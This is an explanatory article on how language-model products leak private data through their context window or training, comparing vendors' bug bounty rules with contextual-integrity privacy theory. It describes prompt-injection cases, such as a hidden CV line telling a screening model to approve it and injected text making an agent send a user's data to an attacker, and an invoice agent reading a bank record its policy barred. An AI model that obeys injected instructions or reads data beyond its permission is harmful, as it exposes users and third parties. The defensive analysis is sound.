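# Data leakage through model context and personal data in model output as security failures in deployed language-model systems

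## What a language model's context holds, and who receives its output

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, usually a word or part of one. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and in use it receives new text and continues it. Companies have used such models to build chat assistants, tools that search an organisation's documents, and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by operating other software. Most of these products work better when the model can read private material, such as mail, files, customer records and notes from earlier conversations, but the model's output can then expose that material to someone who should not have it. Security engineers, privacy scholars, lawyers and the companies that sell the models have all described this problem, and they disagree about which cases count as failures.

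### How a product assembles the context

The *context window* is all the text a model can read when it produces a response. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. It includes the operator's instructions, every message so far, attached documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model can use, the results those tools return, and the response itself as the model writes it. On many of Anthropic's models the window holds up to a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels.

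Suppose a company runs a personnel assistant for its staff, and an employee asks it how much leave she has left. Her question is one line, but the model receives far more text, most of it written by other people.

The context begins with the *system prompt*, the instructions written by the product's operator. Here they might describe the assistant's job, set its tone and forbid it to discuss pay. Users do not normally see them. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session with the coding agent Claude Code, the system prompt loads before anything else, takes up about 4,200 tokens and carries the note "You never see it." The messages come after the system prompt. The software sends the earlier part of the conversation again at each turn, so a remark from an hour ago is still in the context.

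The software then fetches documents from a store and places them in the context, a step called *retrieval*. Microsoft says that when a user enters a prompt in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant looks for relevant material in the company's data, adds it to the prompt, sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response to the user. A Microsoft help page for the product lists what Copilot can draw on, including emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and whatever the user attaches. The employee who asked about leave never sees the full text sent to the model.

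Memories from earlier conversations can also enter the context. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that, with one setting on, relevant information from past conversations may enter new ones. OpenClaw's *Context*, part of the agent software's documentation, distinguishes memory, which can be stored on disk and reloaded later, from context, which is whatever the model's window holds now. A manager might mention a colleague's illness to the personnel assistant in March while arranging cover, and ask it in June to draft an announcement to the whole team. If the software reloads the March note, the illness will be in the context while the model writes for a different audience.

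The last layer of the context comes from tools. A model can only write text, so it cannot open a database or send an email itself. As *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains, the model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request with its own credentials, and the result can go back to the model as further input. An agent repeats this many times. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the cycle as planning, acting, observing the outcome and starting again. Each observation adds text to the context window. To answer the question about leave, the assistant might query the personnel database and receive the employee's whole record when it needed only the number of days.

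By this point, the user's own words are "only a small part of the context", according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

### One sequence, with no record of who may read it

A programmer sees a conversation as a list of separate messages, each labelled with its author, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, shows how the software joins the messages and inserts markers where one speaker stops and another starts. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. The guide compares two chat models that share the same base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead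 of replying to it.

Role labels give weak protection even when they are correct. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models do not reliably track which label a passage carries and rely largely on its style.

Whether disclosing a passage is a leak depends on who may read it, but the labels indicate, at best, who wrote it. In the company's document store, a salary file has an access control list, which names the people and groups who can open it. Retrieval copies the file's text into the context but not the list.

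A developer can try to supply the missing information by writing it into the prompt. The test set *TRAP* (2026) adds a sentence to the user's query saying that the user is either the HR manager, with full access to HR documents, or a general employee with none. The model receives that sentence as more text in its context. A database that enforces a permission returns nothing to the wrong person, but a model with the salary file in its context already has the salary, and whether the figure appears in the answer depends on how the model happens to continue the text. System prompt instructions about what to withhold have the same weakness. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in a list of security risks, warns that such restrictions "may not always be honored".

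It is more dependable to check permissions before text enters the context. Microsoft says Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in user already has permission to open. This approach depends on two assumptions, either of which can fail.

Permission checks protect documents only if the permissions on those documents are right. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) reports an accident with a prototype for supplying company knowledge to agents. In a first evaluation, on a small collection of synthetic documents, its developers had left one setting too broad on a connector, the component that fetches documents from a source. HR and finance content leaked into most queries, yet every permission check passed, because the checks worked as designed but relied on wrong labels.

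The other assumption is that only the signed-in user will read the result. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), gives the example of Alice, who uses an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. The assistant may fetch documents that Alice can open but Bob cannot, even though the reply will go to Bob.

### Leaks from the context and leaks from training

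Private information can reach an output from the context or from the training data. *Context leakage* occurs when information from the context window reaches a recipient who should not have it. Leakage from the training data depends on *memorisation*, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes as a model's tendency to store and reproduce specific training examples or rare sequences. *Position* (2025), which draws on an analysis of 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025, argues that the field has focused disproportionately on memorisation over more pressing harms, such as context leakage.

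Leaks from the context and leaks of memorised data need different repairs. When a salary leaks from the context, software put it there for that request, and an engineer can look for that step and put a check in front of it. A memorised phone number has no such step because it is stored somewhere in the model's parameters. These have no access list, so anyone who can use the model might in principle obtain the number.

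Companies can expose their own documents by continuing a model's training on them, a practice called fine-tuning. Bhatt and colleagues describe a firm that fine-tunes a model on its HR files, including its pay policies, and then gives an employee outside HR access to it. The employee could learn the policies by asking ordinary questions. Even a paraphrase, they point out, would reveal the substance.

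A model can also make statements about a person that neither source contains. It may infer them, as when repeated medical appointments in a calendar suggest an illness, or make them up. Readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model took it from a source, inferred it or made it up.

### Who asks, who receives, and whom the data describes

Any account of a leak involves four roles. The *requester* gives the model its task. The *recipient* is anyone who receives the model's output or the effects of its actions, whether or not they wrote the request. The *operator* runs the product and writes its system prompt. The *data subject* is the person whom a piece of personal data describes. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

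When the employee asks about her own leave, she is the requester, recipient and data subject, and little can go wrong. When Alice replies to Bob about a third colleague's performance, Alice is the requester, Bob the recipient and the colleague the data subject. The colleague may never have used the assistant and may never hear of the message. Anthropic draws a related distinction in its published constitution for its models, between "principals", such as operators and users, on whose behalf the model should act, and third parties, whose interests it should weigh without taking their instructions. Data subjects are often third parties.

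Recipients are also easy to miss, because a model's output can go to more places than the user's screen. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) stresses that sensitive data can leak at any step of an agent's work. If the personnel assistant searches the web for a job candidate's name and former employer, the search company receives both before the assistant writes a reply.

### Basic security terms

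*Confidentiality* means that information reaches only those with permission to have it.

*Authorisation* is the granting of that permission, and of permission to act. An *access boundary* separates what a person or program may read or do from what it may not. An agent usually has wider access than any one person who uses it, so it may be able to do things that the requester is not authorised to have done. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that handles invoices. Someone asks it to pay a new recipient. The agent opens the recipient's confidential bank record and the payment policy at the same time, finds that the recipient has failed verification, and refuses to pay. The refusal is correct, but the agent has still read a record that the policy barred it from reading, even though the requester may have been honest.

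A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system's design, code or settings through which someone can get past its protections.

*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The model, which was supposed to score the CV, follows the hidden instruction. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem entirely, because a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

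### Six outputs from a personnel assistant

Return to the company's personnel assistant. Over some months it produces these six outputs:

1. It tells an employee a colleague's salary, from a file the employee cannot open.
2. It sends a hiring manager a candidate's background check, which the recruiter may read but the manager does not need.
3. It states a private person's phone number, which the model memorised in training.
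4. It recites its system prompt.
5. It invents a home address for a named person.
6. It insults the user.

Somebody at the company will object to each of these outputs. Sorting them is harder, partly because the descriptions above include facts that the outputs do not show. The phone number and the address both look plausible, so a reader cannot tell that the model learned the number in training and made up the address. Even the salary might have been a guess, as far as the reader can tell.

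Permission does not settle the question either, because the answer depends on whose permission one checks. The assistant's account could open the salary file, but the employee could not. With the background check, everyone may have opened only what they were allowed to open. The complaint is that the manager did not need the information, and access lists seldom record whether someone does. No access list controlled by the company ever covered the phone number, which may be in a public directory.

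The harm also falls on different people. The system prompt belongs to the operator. Disclosing it may do no harm if it contains only advice on tone, but may do considerable harm if someone has pasted a password into it. The invented address reveals no fact about the person named, but a stranger could still go there and disturb whoever lives at that address. The insult contains no information worth protecting, and it is the only one of the six outputs that mainly harms the user. The list doesn't mention an attacker, and although an adversary could have provoked several of these outputs, a user asking an ordinary question could have done so too.

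Four groups judge such cases by different tests. AI vendors, who decide which reports to treat as security faults, look for a result that gives someone data or powers across an access boundary. Followers of *contextual integrity*, the theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, ask whether this information should have gone to this recipient. Test sets such as *AgentCIScope* (2026) therefore specify the participants in each task and which details are protected. System designers hold that a model cannot be trusted to decide who should receive a document, so they look for the failure in the software that let the document into the context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) takes this approach. Lawyers and regulators who apply data-protection law ask whether an organisation has handled the data subject's information lawfully, fairly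 and accurately, even if there was no break-in and no secret was disclosed.

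## Security as a crossed access boundary, the view of AI vendors

Companies that sell language models ask outsiders to report faults in them. Many run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays the first person to report a flaw the company accepts as genuine. The large vendors classify reports mainly by whether anyone gained data or powers they were not authorised to have. If someone did, as when an assistant reveals a stranger's email, the report describes a vulnerability. If nobody did, as when an assistant swears at its user, the report may still describe something harmful, but the company usually sends it to another team and often pays nothing for it.

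### Why a boundary makes a good test

This test is attractive mainly because people can settle it by checking facts outside the text. If an assistant tells a payroll manager that a certain engineer earns £61,000, that is an ordinary answer, but the same statement to a junior colleague is a leak. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by looking up which file the figure came from and whether the reader's account could open it. Two engineers with very different ideas about what a responsible chatbot should say ought to reach the same verdict.

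Identifying a crossed access boundary also tends to show what needs fixing. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, where someone has found a loophole that needs fixing, from *abuse risks*, which are often inherent in a product's features. Google often wants to keep such features and add safeguards, whereas no vendor wants to keep a feature that gives one customer's files to another.

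The test also needs no special rules for AI. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sets out this position without fully endorsing it. On this view, if a flaw leaks sensitive user data, the vendor should pay to fix it, whether the attacker used prompt injection or SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. The paper compares complaints about content to complaining that a spell-checker improves the spelling of abusive and false text as readily as any other, which nobody could submit as a bug.

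Investigating reports also takes staff time. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that Google's bounty for generative AI received over 140 reports in its first year, and that about one in six led a product team to change something. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). That programme is separate from the AI bounty, but a team that had to investigate every strange chatbot answer as a possible vulnerability would have the same trouble and would be slower to reach real leaks.

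### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft has published the most detailed version of this view, a table that its security staff use as a guide when they rate reports about AI systems. They also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Microsoft rates prompt injection Critical if, with no action by the victim, it lets an attacker exfiltrate the victim's data (send it somewhere the attacker can read it) or perform privileged actions on the victim's behalf. The rating drops one level, to Important, if the victim has to do something, such as click a link. Microsoft also lists a third result, in which the attacker only influences what the model writes, but leaves its severity blank. The same technique might therefore have no rating if it only changes the text an assistant writes for another user, but be rated Critical if it makes the assistant post that user's inbox to a website without any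 action by the user.

A second group covers attackers who learn something by questioning the model itself. Here Microsoft rates the finding by the class of the data exposed:

| What the attacker learns or obtains | Highly confidential or confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users' inputs | Important | Low | Low |
| A copy of a record from the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
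| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft counts these only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", for which it gives no figure. The condition makes sense because a model can produce a plausible salary or diagnosis for almost anyone on request, and an attacker who cannot tell the true answers from the false ones gains little. In its example of a copied training record, Microsoft adds that the attacker could not have made the copy without access to the model.

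The table does not cover every leak from an AI product. If someone obtains the data by another route, such as a badly configured storage account, Microsoft applies its ordinary classification for online services. The two documents sometimes rate similar losses differently. Under the ordinary classification, a missing access control that exposes another customer's sensitive data is Critical, but the table rates extracting another user's confidential input from a model as Important at most. Severity therefore depends partly on how the data leaked, as well as on whose data it was. Microsoft does not explain the difference, though it may be partly due to uncertainty about what a model's answers prove.

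The data classes come from that ordinary classification, and they measure damage to businesses. Data is highly confidential if its misuse would do significant harm to the business or to its shareholders, partners or customers, and confidential if the harm would be moderate. General data is business data not meant for the public. The definitions don't cover harm to a person the data describes unless that person belongs to one of the named groups. For example, the release of a rejected job applicant's medical note from an employer's files could hurt the applicant badly and barely affect the employer. Microsoft might well class the note as confidential, since a company can lose customers over such a leak, but under these definitions the reason would be the harm to the company.

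Microsoft lists content problems separately and gives them no severity ratings, deciding only whether a report is in scope for investigation. The eleven categories include hate speech, sexual content, election misinformation, unfair treatment of groups, and help with chemical or biological weapons, but not privacy. Microsoft notes that the list is not exhaustive and may change, so reports about personal data are not ruled out. Still, someone who finds that a model outputs a private person's details without being asked for them, and with no breach of access, has no obvious category for the report.

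### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic divide their bounties

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, applies a similar test and offers cash rewards. Google had previously handled AI reports within its programme for abuse risks, and its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the separate programme as a way to make scope and rewards clearer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue belongs in the new programme if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of it.

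SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists eight kinds of qualifying attack. Most have an identifiable victim, as when the attacker changes someone's account or data, leaks sensitive information without the user's approval, persistently manipulates the victim's AI environment, or causes a lasting denial of service. Another covers phishing through web code that an attacker plants on Google-branded pages for other users to see. The rest cover data exfiltration more generally, theft of model parameters, and unauthorised use of server-side features.

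Google pays the most for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data. It pays up to $20,000 for these in its flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 in a second tier. For reports of sensitive data leaks, it pays up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in other products. Multipliers can raise the largest reward to $30,000. Google asks people to report content problems through each product's feedback tools, where it can also collect details of the model and the context.

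Both outlets list prompt injection among Google's exclusions, which seems inconsistent with its offer to pay for data leaks. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo of Google at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, helps explain this. It describes the programme as covering data exfiltration and harmful actions caused by *indirect* prompt injection, where the hostile instruction is in something the model reads, such as an email or web page, rather than typed by the user. Google evidently pays for attacks in which someone else's text makes the model act against its user, but not for merely showing that a model can be made to disobey.

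Google made a related distinction for memorised data in its 2023 criteria. It accepted attacks that reconstructed training examples if they leaked sensitive, non-public information, and excluded those that recovered public or harmless text.

OpenAI runs two bounty programmes. Its security bounty takes reports that users can reach data, features or functions beyond their permissions. In March 2026 it added a safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from both programmes sort the submissions and may transfer them from one programme to the other.

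OpenAI put attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak the user's sensitive information under its safety bounty. Microsoft would call the same event a security vulnerability, and perhaps a Critical one. The difference may be partly one of labels, since OpenAI does pay for reports of these attacks. But OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time, a condition that Microsoft's table lacks. The safety bounty also covers models revealing OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about their reasoning. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, though OpenAI periodically runs private bounties for jailbreaks that involve particular harms, such as biological risks.

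Anthropic separates security vulnerabilities from problems with model output more sharply than the other vendors do. The May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty limit the programme to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. They exclude "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and *hallucinations* (statements a model has made up), which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded content issues in much the same way. The 2026 rules do not mention prompt injection by name. A researcher who made Claude send a user's file to a stranger would probably have to show that a fault in the surrounding software allowed it.

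Anthropic does pay for some jailbreaks through a programme with a different purpose, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It offers up to $35,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of questions, if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. The amount reflects how dangerous the information is and how broadly the technique works, and a jailbreak can earn the full amount without exposing any private data.

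### Why vendors send jailbreaks and bad content elsewhere

Brown and Jaycox, who worked on Google's programme, gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of it. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who typed it, so harm to anyone else is hard to assess. Second, a bounty pays the first person to report a flaw, but duplicate jailbreaks are hard to recognise. If one researcher asks for forbidden text as a poem and another asks for it as a song, it is unclear whether they have found one flaw or two. Third, any model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so a complete repair may be infeasible. Brown and Jaycox added that jailbreaks have real negative effects, and that Google planned to fund research into ways of classifying them.

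Those reasons apply much less to leaks. When data passes from one account to another, there is an identifiable victim, and two reports of the same missing check are duplicates even if their prompts look very different.

Leaks can still be hard to reproduce, which is one of the difficulties Brown and Jaycox describe. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may expose a document one time and not the next. Small differences in a model's tuning or instructions can have the same effect. Even with a clear report and a screen recording, Google's staff could not always tell whether they were testing incorrectly, the report was mistaken, or the fault appeared only about once in a hundred attempts.

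OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold keeps the work of checking reports manageable, but it is a poor measure of danger. A malicious email that hijacks an assistant one time in ten falls far below the threshold, yet an attacker who sends it to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail could still expect about 1,000 leaks. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, sending seven copies to a single victim gives the attacker a slightly better than even chance of at least one leak. A low success rate is therefore a weak reason to leave a flaw unfixed, though it is a good reason to ask the researcher for more evidence.

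### What the vendors' published policies accept

Four large companies might not be typical. Piao and colleagues looked at 264 companies, taken from product lists that Gartner, a technology research firm, publishes in nine AI-related categories. For each company they searched bounty platforms, the web and a standard file in which websites publish security contacts. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies and collected policies from the other 168. Only 48 companies explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

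The researchers divided the relevant text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them coded the same 100 passages separately. Their agreement was strong, at 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, a scale that discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1. They then counted how often the policies placed each kind of problem in or out of scope. These are the counts most relevant to leaks and to content:

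| Problem, as the policies describe it | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The pattern fits the boundary test well, since every policy that mentioned data access or authorisation accepted it as a security problem. Piao and colleagues observe that vendors are most likely to accept an AI problem when the policy describes it by the security property it violates, and less likely when the policy uses a fashionable name for the technique or describes consequences outside traditional security. Four policies ruled out either information disclosure or data leakage, though both terms could describe much the same event as unauthorised data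 access, which suggests that wording matters even for leaks. The numbers are too small to support a finer comparison.

When vendors gave a reason for an exclusion in their policies, the most common was a lack of demonstrable impact, which appeared eight times. The other reasons were that the vendor considered the behaviour expected (seven times), that it was hard to reproduce (five), that the risk was low (four), and that the vendor could not patch the fault (two).

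These counts cover written rules, so they do not show how vendors treat the reports they receive. Policies that do not mention AI vulnerabilities are particularly hard to interpret. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy, but it had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. The sample also leaves out most of the small firms that buy a chatbot and add it to an existing product. Data collection ended in August 2025, before Google opened its AI programme and OpenAI opened its safety bounty.

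### Who draws the boundary?

A vendor that defines what counts as a vulnerability also decides what it must repair, and critics can point to places where the definition seems to favor the vendor. Microsoft's table rates theft of a confidential model as Critical but extraction of another user's confidential input as Important. OpenAI's safety bounty explicitly covers the company's own proprietary information. Piao and colleagues suspect that vendors accept model extraction as a vulnerability so consistently because their own intellectual property is at stake.

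Vendors also make the final decision about what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything its tables leave out, and Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. A company can also use a product setting to place the boundary, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic does not count this as a vulnerability and holds the user who switched the mode on responsible.

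Piao and colleagues also find it worrying that some vendors exclude problems because they cannot fix them, which means the vendors are shipping products they admit "can never be fixed, or at least not directly". The excluded problems are a substantial share of reported failures. Of some 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the researchers' sample, 47 per cent concerned toxic content or false or misleading information, and 11 per cent concerned compromises of privacy. The true balance may be different, because the database relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover conspicuous failures than security flaws that a company repairs quietly.

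Vendors reply that a bounty's scope lists only what they will pay outsiders to find, and that they never meant it to cover everything that matters. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI argued that model safety issues are poorly suited to bounties because they are not separate, directly fixable flaws. Companies deal with these issues through training, monitoring and research, and most have a channel for complaints. They have also widened what they pay for, as OpenAI did with its safety bounty.

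Some evidence doesn't fit the charge that vendors are self-interested. Google pays its largest reward for attacks on users' accounts and data, ahead of theft of its models. Its payments have also been substantial, at a little over $50,000 for generative AI reports in the bounty's first year and more than $400,000 at a single event in Tokyo in April 2025. Vendors don't always require silence in return. Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence", although Google does require researchers to allow time for a repair before they publish. But Anthropic requires participants in its jailbreak programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

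This is a good defence of how vendors spend their bounty money, but a less convincing defence of the boundary test as a complete account of leaks. Few people would dispute that a security failure has occurred when someone obtains data that their permissions rule out. It is harder to accept that no failure has occurred when everyone stays within their permissions, because the test doesn't check whether those permissions are right. In the Context Kubernetes accident, HR and finance content leaked although nobody had crossed a boundary according to the permissions on record. An organisation that wants the test to protect people has to get its permissions right first, because a vendor's severity table cannot correct them.

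### A salary from a closed file

The test works best on cases like the personnel assistant's first output, which gave an employee a colleague's salary from a file that the company's permissions bar the employee from opening. The failure is complete once the employee has read the figure, whether they set out to trick the assistant or asked an idle question, and whether or not the answer was polite.

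The leak's severity would depend on how the salary got out. Microsoft's ratings apply to its own products, but the company could use them as a guide. If the assistant simply fetched the file for the wrong person, the closest match is the ordinary entry for an unprivileged user who reaches data meant for a privileged user, which Microsoft rates Important. If the employee had instead hidden an instruction in a document, and the payroll manager's assistant read it and sent the salary back without any action by the manager, the leak would be a Critical prompt injection. Leaking a salary from a different company that used the same service would also be Critical, because the data would have crossed from one *tenant*, or customer, to another.

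The model's supplier might have no obligation in any of these cases. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for instance, does not cover systems that third parties operate. If the employer built the assistant and its retrieval software failed to check the employee's permissions, the employer is responsible for fixing it.

Before starting the repair, an engineer needs to confirm that the figure came from the file, because the assistant might have guessed it from the colleague's job title. The engineer can test this by putting an unlikely salary, such as £61,437, into a test copy of the file and asking the same question several times from an account that cannot open the copy. If the assistant answers with that number, it is reading the file.

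## Privacy as appropriate information flow, the view from contextual integrity

The personnel assistant's second output, a candidate's background check sent to a hiring manager, may pass the access-boundary test, but the candidate might still feel betrayed. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to account for complaints of this kind.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, was mainly concerned with surveillance in public, such as closed-circuit television and shops' loyalty cards, which she thought the leading theories of privacy handled badly. Her alternative draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life has distinct spheres. Each setting has norms about what information is appropriate to reveal there and how it may be shared afterwards, and privacy requires respect for both kinds of norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy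 as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives everyday examples. A physician may ask a patient's age, but a bank teller may not. An airline has to know a passenger's destination but should not ask whom the passenger will meet there.

### The five parameters

Nissenbaum's later work describes every movement of personal information, or *flow*, by five parameters: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes. Passages that Internet2, a university technology consortium, transcribed from her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) list many such terms. For instance, the recipient may have to keep the information confidential, or may receive it only if they need it or if the data subject consents. In other cases the law compels disclosure, or the recipient buys the data.

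A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its setting, or at least does not violate them. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because norms may be unwritten, approximate or known only locally. Norms apply to people in their roles, such as doctor or tenant. She holds that nobody can judge a flow until all five parameters are specified.

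Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. Tenants give landlords details of their finances, and taxpayers report their earnings, without losing privacy, because those flows are appropriate. Nissenbaum does not count a data leak as a privacy harm in itself, because harm depends on whether the flow was appropriate. By the same standard, withholding information can also be a failure, so *Privacy Conductor* treats wrongly blocking a document as a norm violation, just like wrongly releasing one.

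### The background check, one parameter at a time

Suppose the company's usual practice is for the recruiter to order a background report with the candidate's agreement, read it in confidence, and tell the hiring manager only whether the candidate passed. One day the recruiter asks the assistant to brief the manager before an interview, and the assistant includes the whole report, which lists a conviction from fifteen years ago.

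The data subject is the candidate, the recipient is the hiring manager, and the information is a full background report. The sender is the assistant, acting for the recruiter. The assistant's role matters because norms apply to roles, and *Position* criticises studies that name a language model as the sender without saying in what capacity it acts. The transmission principle is confidentiality, since the candidate agreed to the check on the understanding that the report would stay with the recruiter. The assistant broke that condition, so the flow was inappropriate.

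Each row below changes one parameter and leaves the company's access lists as they were.

| Parameter changed | The new flow | Verdict under the company's norms |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The report is the manager's own, from an earlier application | Appropriate, if staff may see reports about themselves |
| Sender | The candidate sends the manager the report | Appropriate, because the duty of confidence binds the recruiter |
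| Recipient | The report goes to a company lawyer who advises on convictions | Appropriate, if legal advice is a normal part of vetting |
| Information type | The manager learns only that the candidate passed | Appropriate, because this is the usual practice |
| Transmission principle | The candidate has asked the recruiter to show the manager the report | Appropriate, because she has released the recruiter from the duty |

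A change can also make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Telling the manager only that the candidate passed is harmless, but if the assistant sent that result to the candidate's current employer, who may not know that she has applied elsewhere, she could lose her job.

The parameters are not fully independent. In the second row, the candidate sends her own report voluntarily, so the terms of the flow change along with the sender. The verdicts also depend on the practice assumed at the start. If managers at the company did the vetting themselves, and candidates knew it, the original message would have been routine.

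Engineers often use fewer parameters. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) defines a function ψ(*a*, *ρ*), which equals 1 if disclosing attribute *a* to someone in role *ρ* is appropriate, and 0 if it is not. These two inputs are enough for the paper's example, in which an insurance agent may receive a patient's policy details but not information meant for the treating physician. For a background report and a hiring manager, ψ would be 0. It would still be 0 after the candidate asked the recruiter to share the report, because her request is not one of the function's inputs. The simplification is reasonable where the terms of disclosure never vary, but they do vary in hiring.

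### Permission to read and permission to pass on

An access list specifies who may read a file, but not whom a reader may pass its contents to or for what purpose. Someone who receives information in confidence, for example, may read it but not repeat it.

Agents face the same gap whenever they use a tool. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, point out that ordinary tool permissions control whether an agent may call a tool, but not which facts from its context it may include in the call. In their example, an agent may see a customer's occupation to route a support request, but may not send it to a marketing service.

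Dong and colleagues connect this to *data minimisation*, the principle that nobody should collect, use or share more personal data than a purpose requires. They count a disclosure as a violation if it goes to an inappropriate recipient, serves an incompatible purpose or exceeds what the task needs. Minimisation would have prevented the assistant's mistake, because the manager needed only a pass-or-fail result.

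Nissenbaum rejects any definition of privacy as data minimisation. An example in *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, helps show why. Many patients would not mind if their doctor shared their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. Selling only names and diagnoses, the least the marketer could use, would still be unacceptable. Minimisation limits data to what a purpose requires, so someone must first decide whether the purpose is legitimate.

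### Norms a computer can check

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) translated part of the theory into *temporal logic*, a formal language that can state that something happened earlier or will happen later. The resulting model can express provisions of American privacy laws on health, finance and children's data.

Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the model works. It represents an organisation's activity as a *trace*, a sequence that alternates between states (who holds which role and knows what) and actions (who sent what to whom). Norms then divide traces into those that respect privacy and those that do not. A positive norm states that a transmission may occur if some condition holds. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, has one that lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment.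 A negative norm states that a transmission may occur only if a condition holds, as when HIPAA requires a patient's authorisation before most disclosures of psychotherapy notes. A transmission must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies:

permitted = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

The company's practice could become two positive norms and one negative norm:

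- P₁: a recruiter may tell a hiring manager whether a candidate passed.
- P₂: a recruiter may send a hiring manager the report if, at some earlier time, the candidate asked for this.
- N₁: a recruiter may send information about a candidate only if the candidate has not withdrawn.

The assistant's message satisfies N₁ but neither P₁ nor P₂, so a program would reject it. If the log contained an earlier request from the candidate, P₂ would hold and the program would allow the same message.

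Some norms can't be checked when data is sent. PrivaCI's *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* gives the example of a clause in American financial privacy law that requires a bank to notify customers if it shares their non-public data with unaffiliated companies, but lets the notice come before or after the sharing. A program that checks only the sharing can't determine whether a notice will follow. Datta and colleagues therefore check logs afterwards. Their algorithm marks each fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and outputs the rest for a later check. They tested it on simulated logs against the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule. The parts left at the end often concern purposes and beliefs that a human auditor has to judge, such as whether a hospital suspected a crime when it reported a death to the police.

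### Finding norms by survey

A programmer can translate the text of a statute, but many customs are unwritten. Researchers have tried to infer these customs by asking people to rate short invented scenarios, called *vignettes*, that vary one parameter or another.

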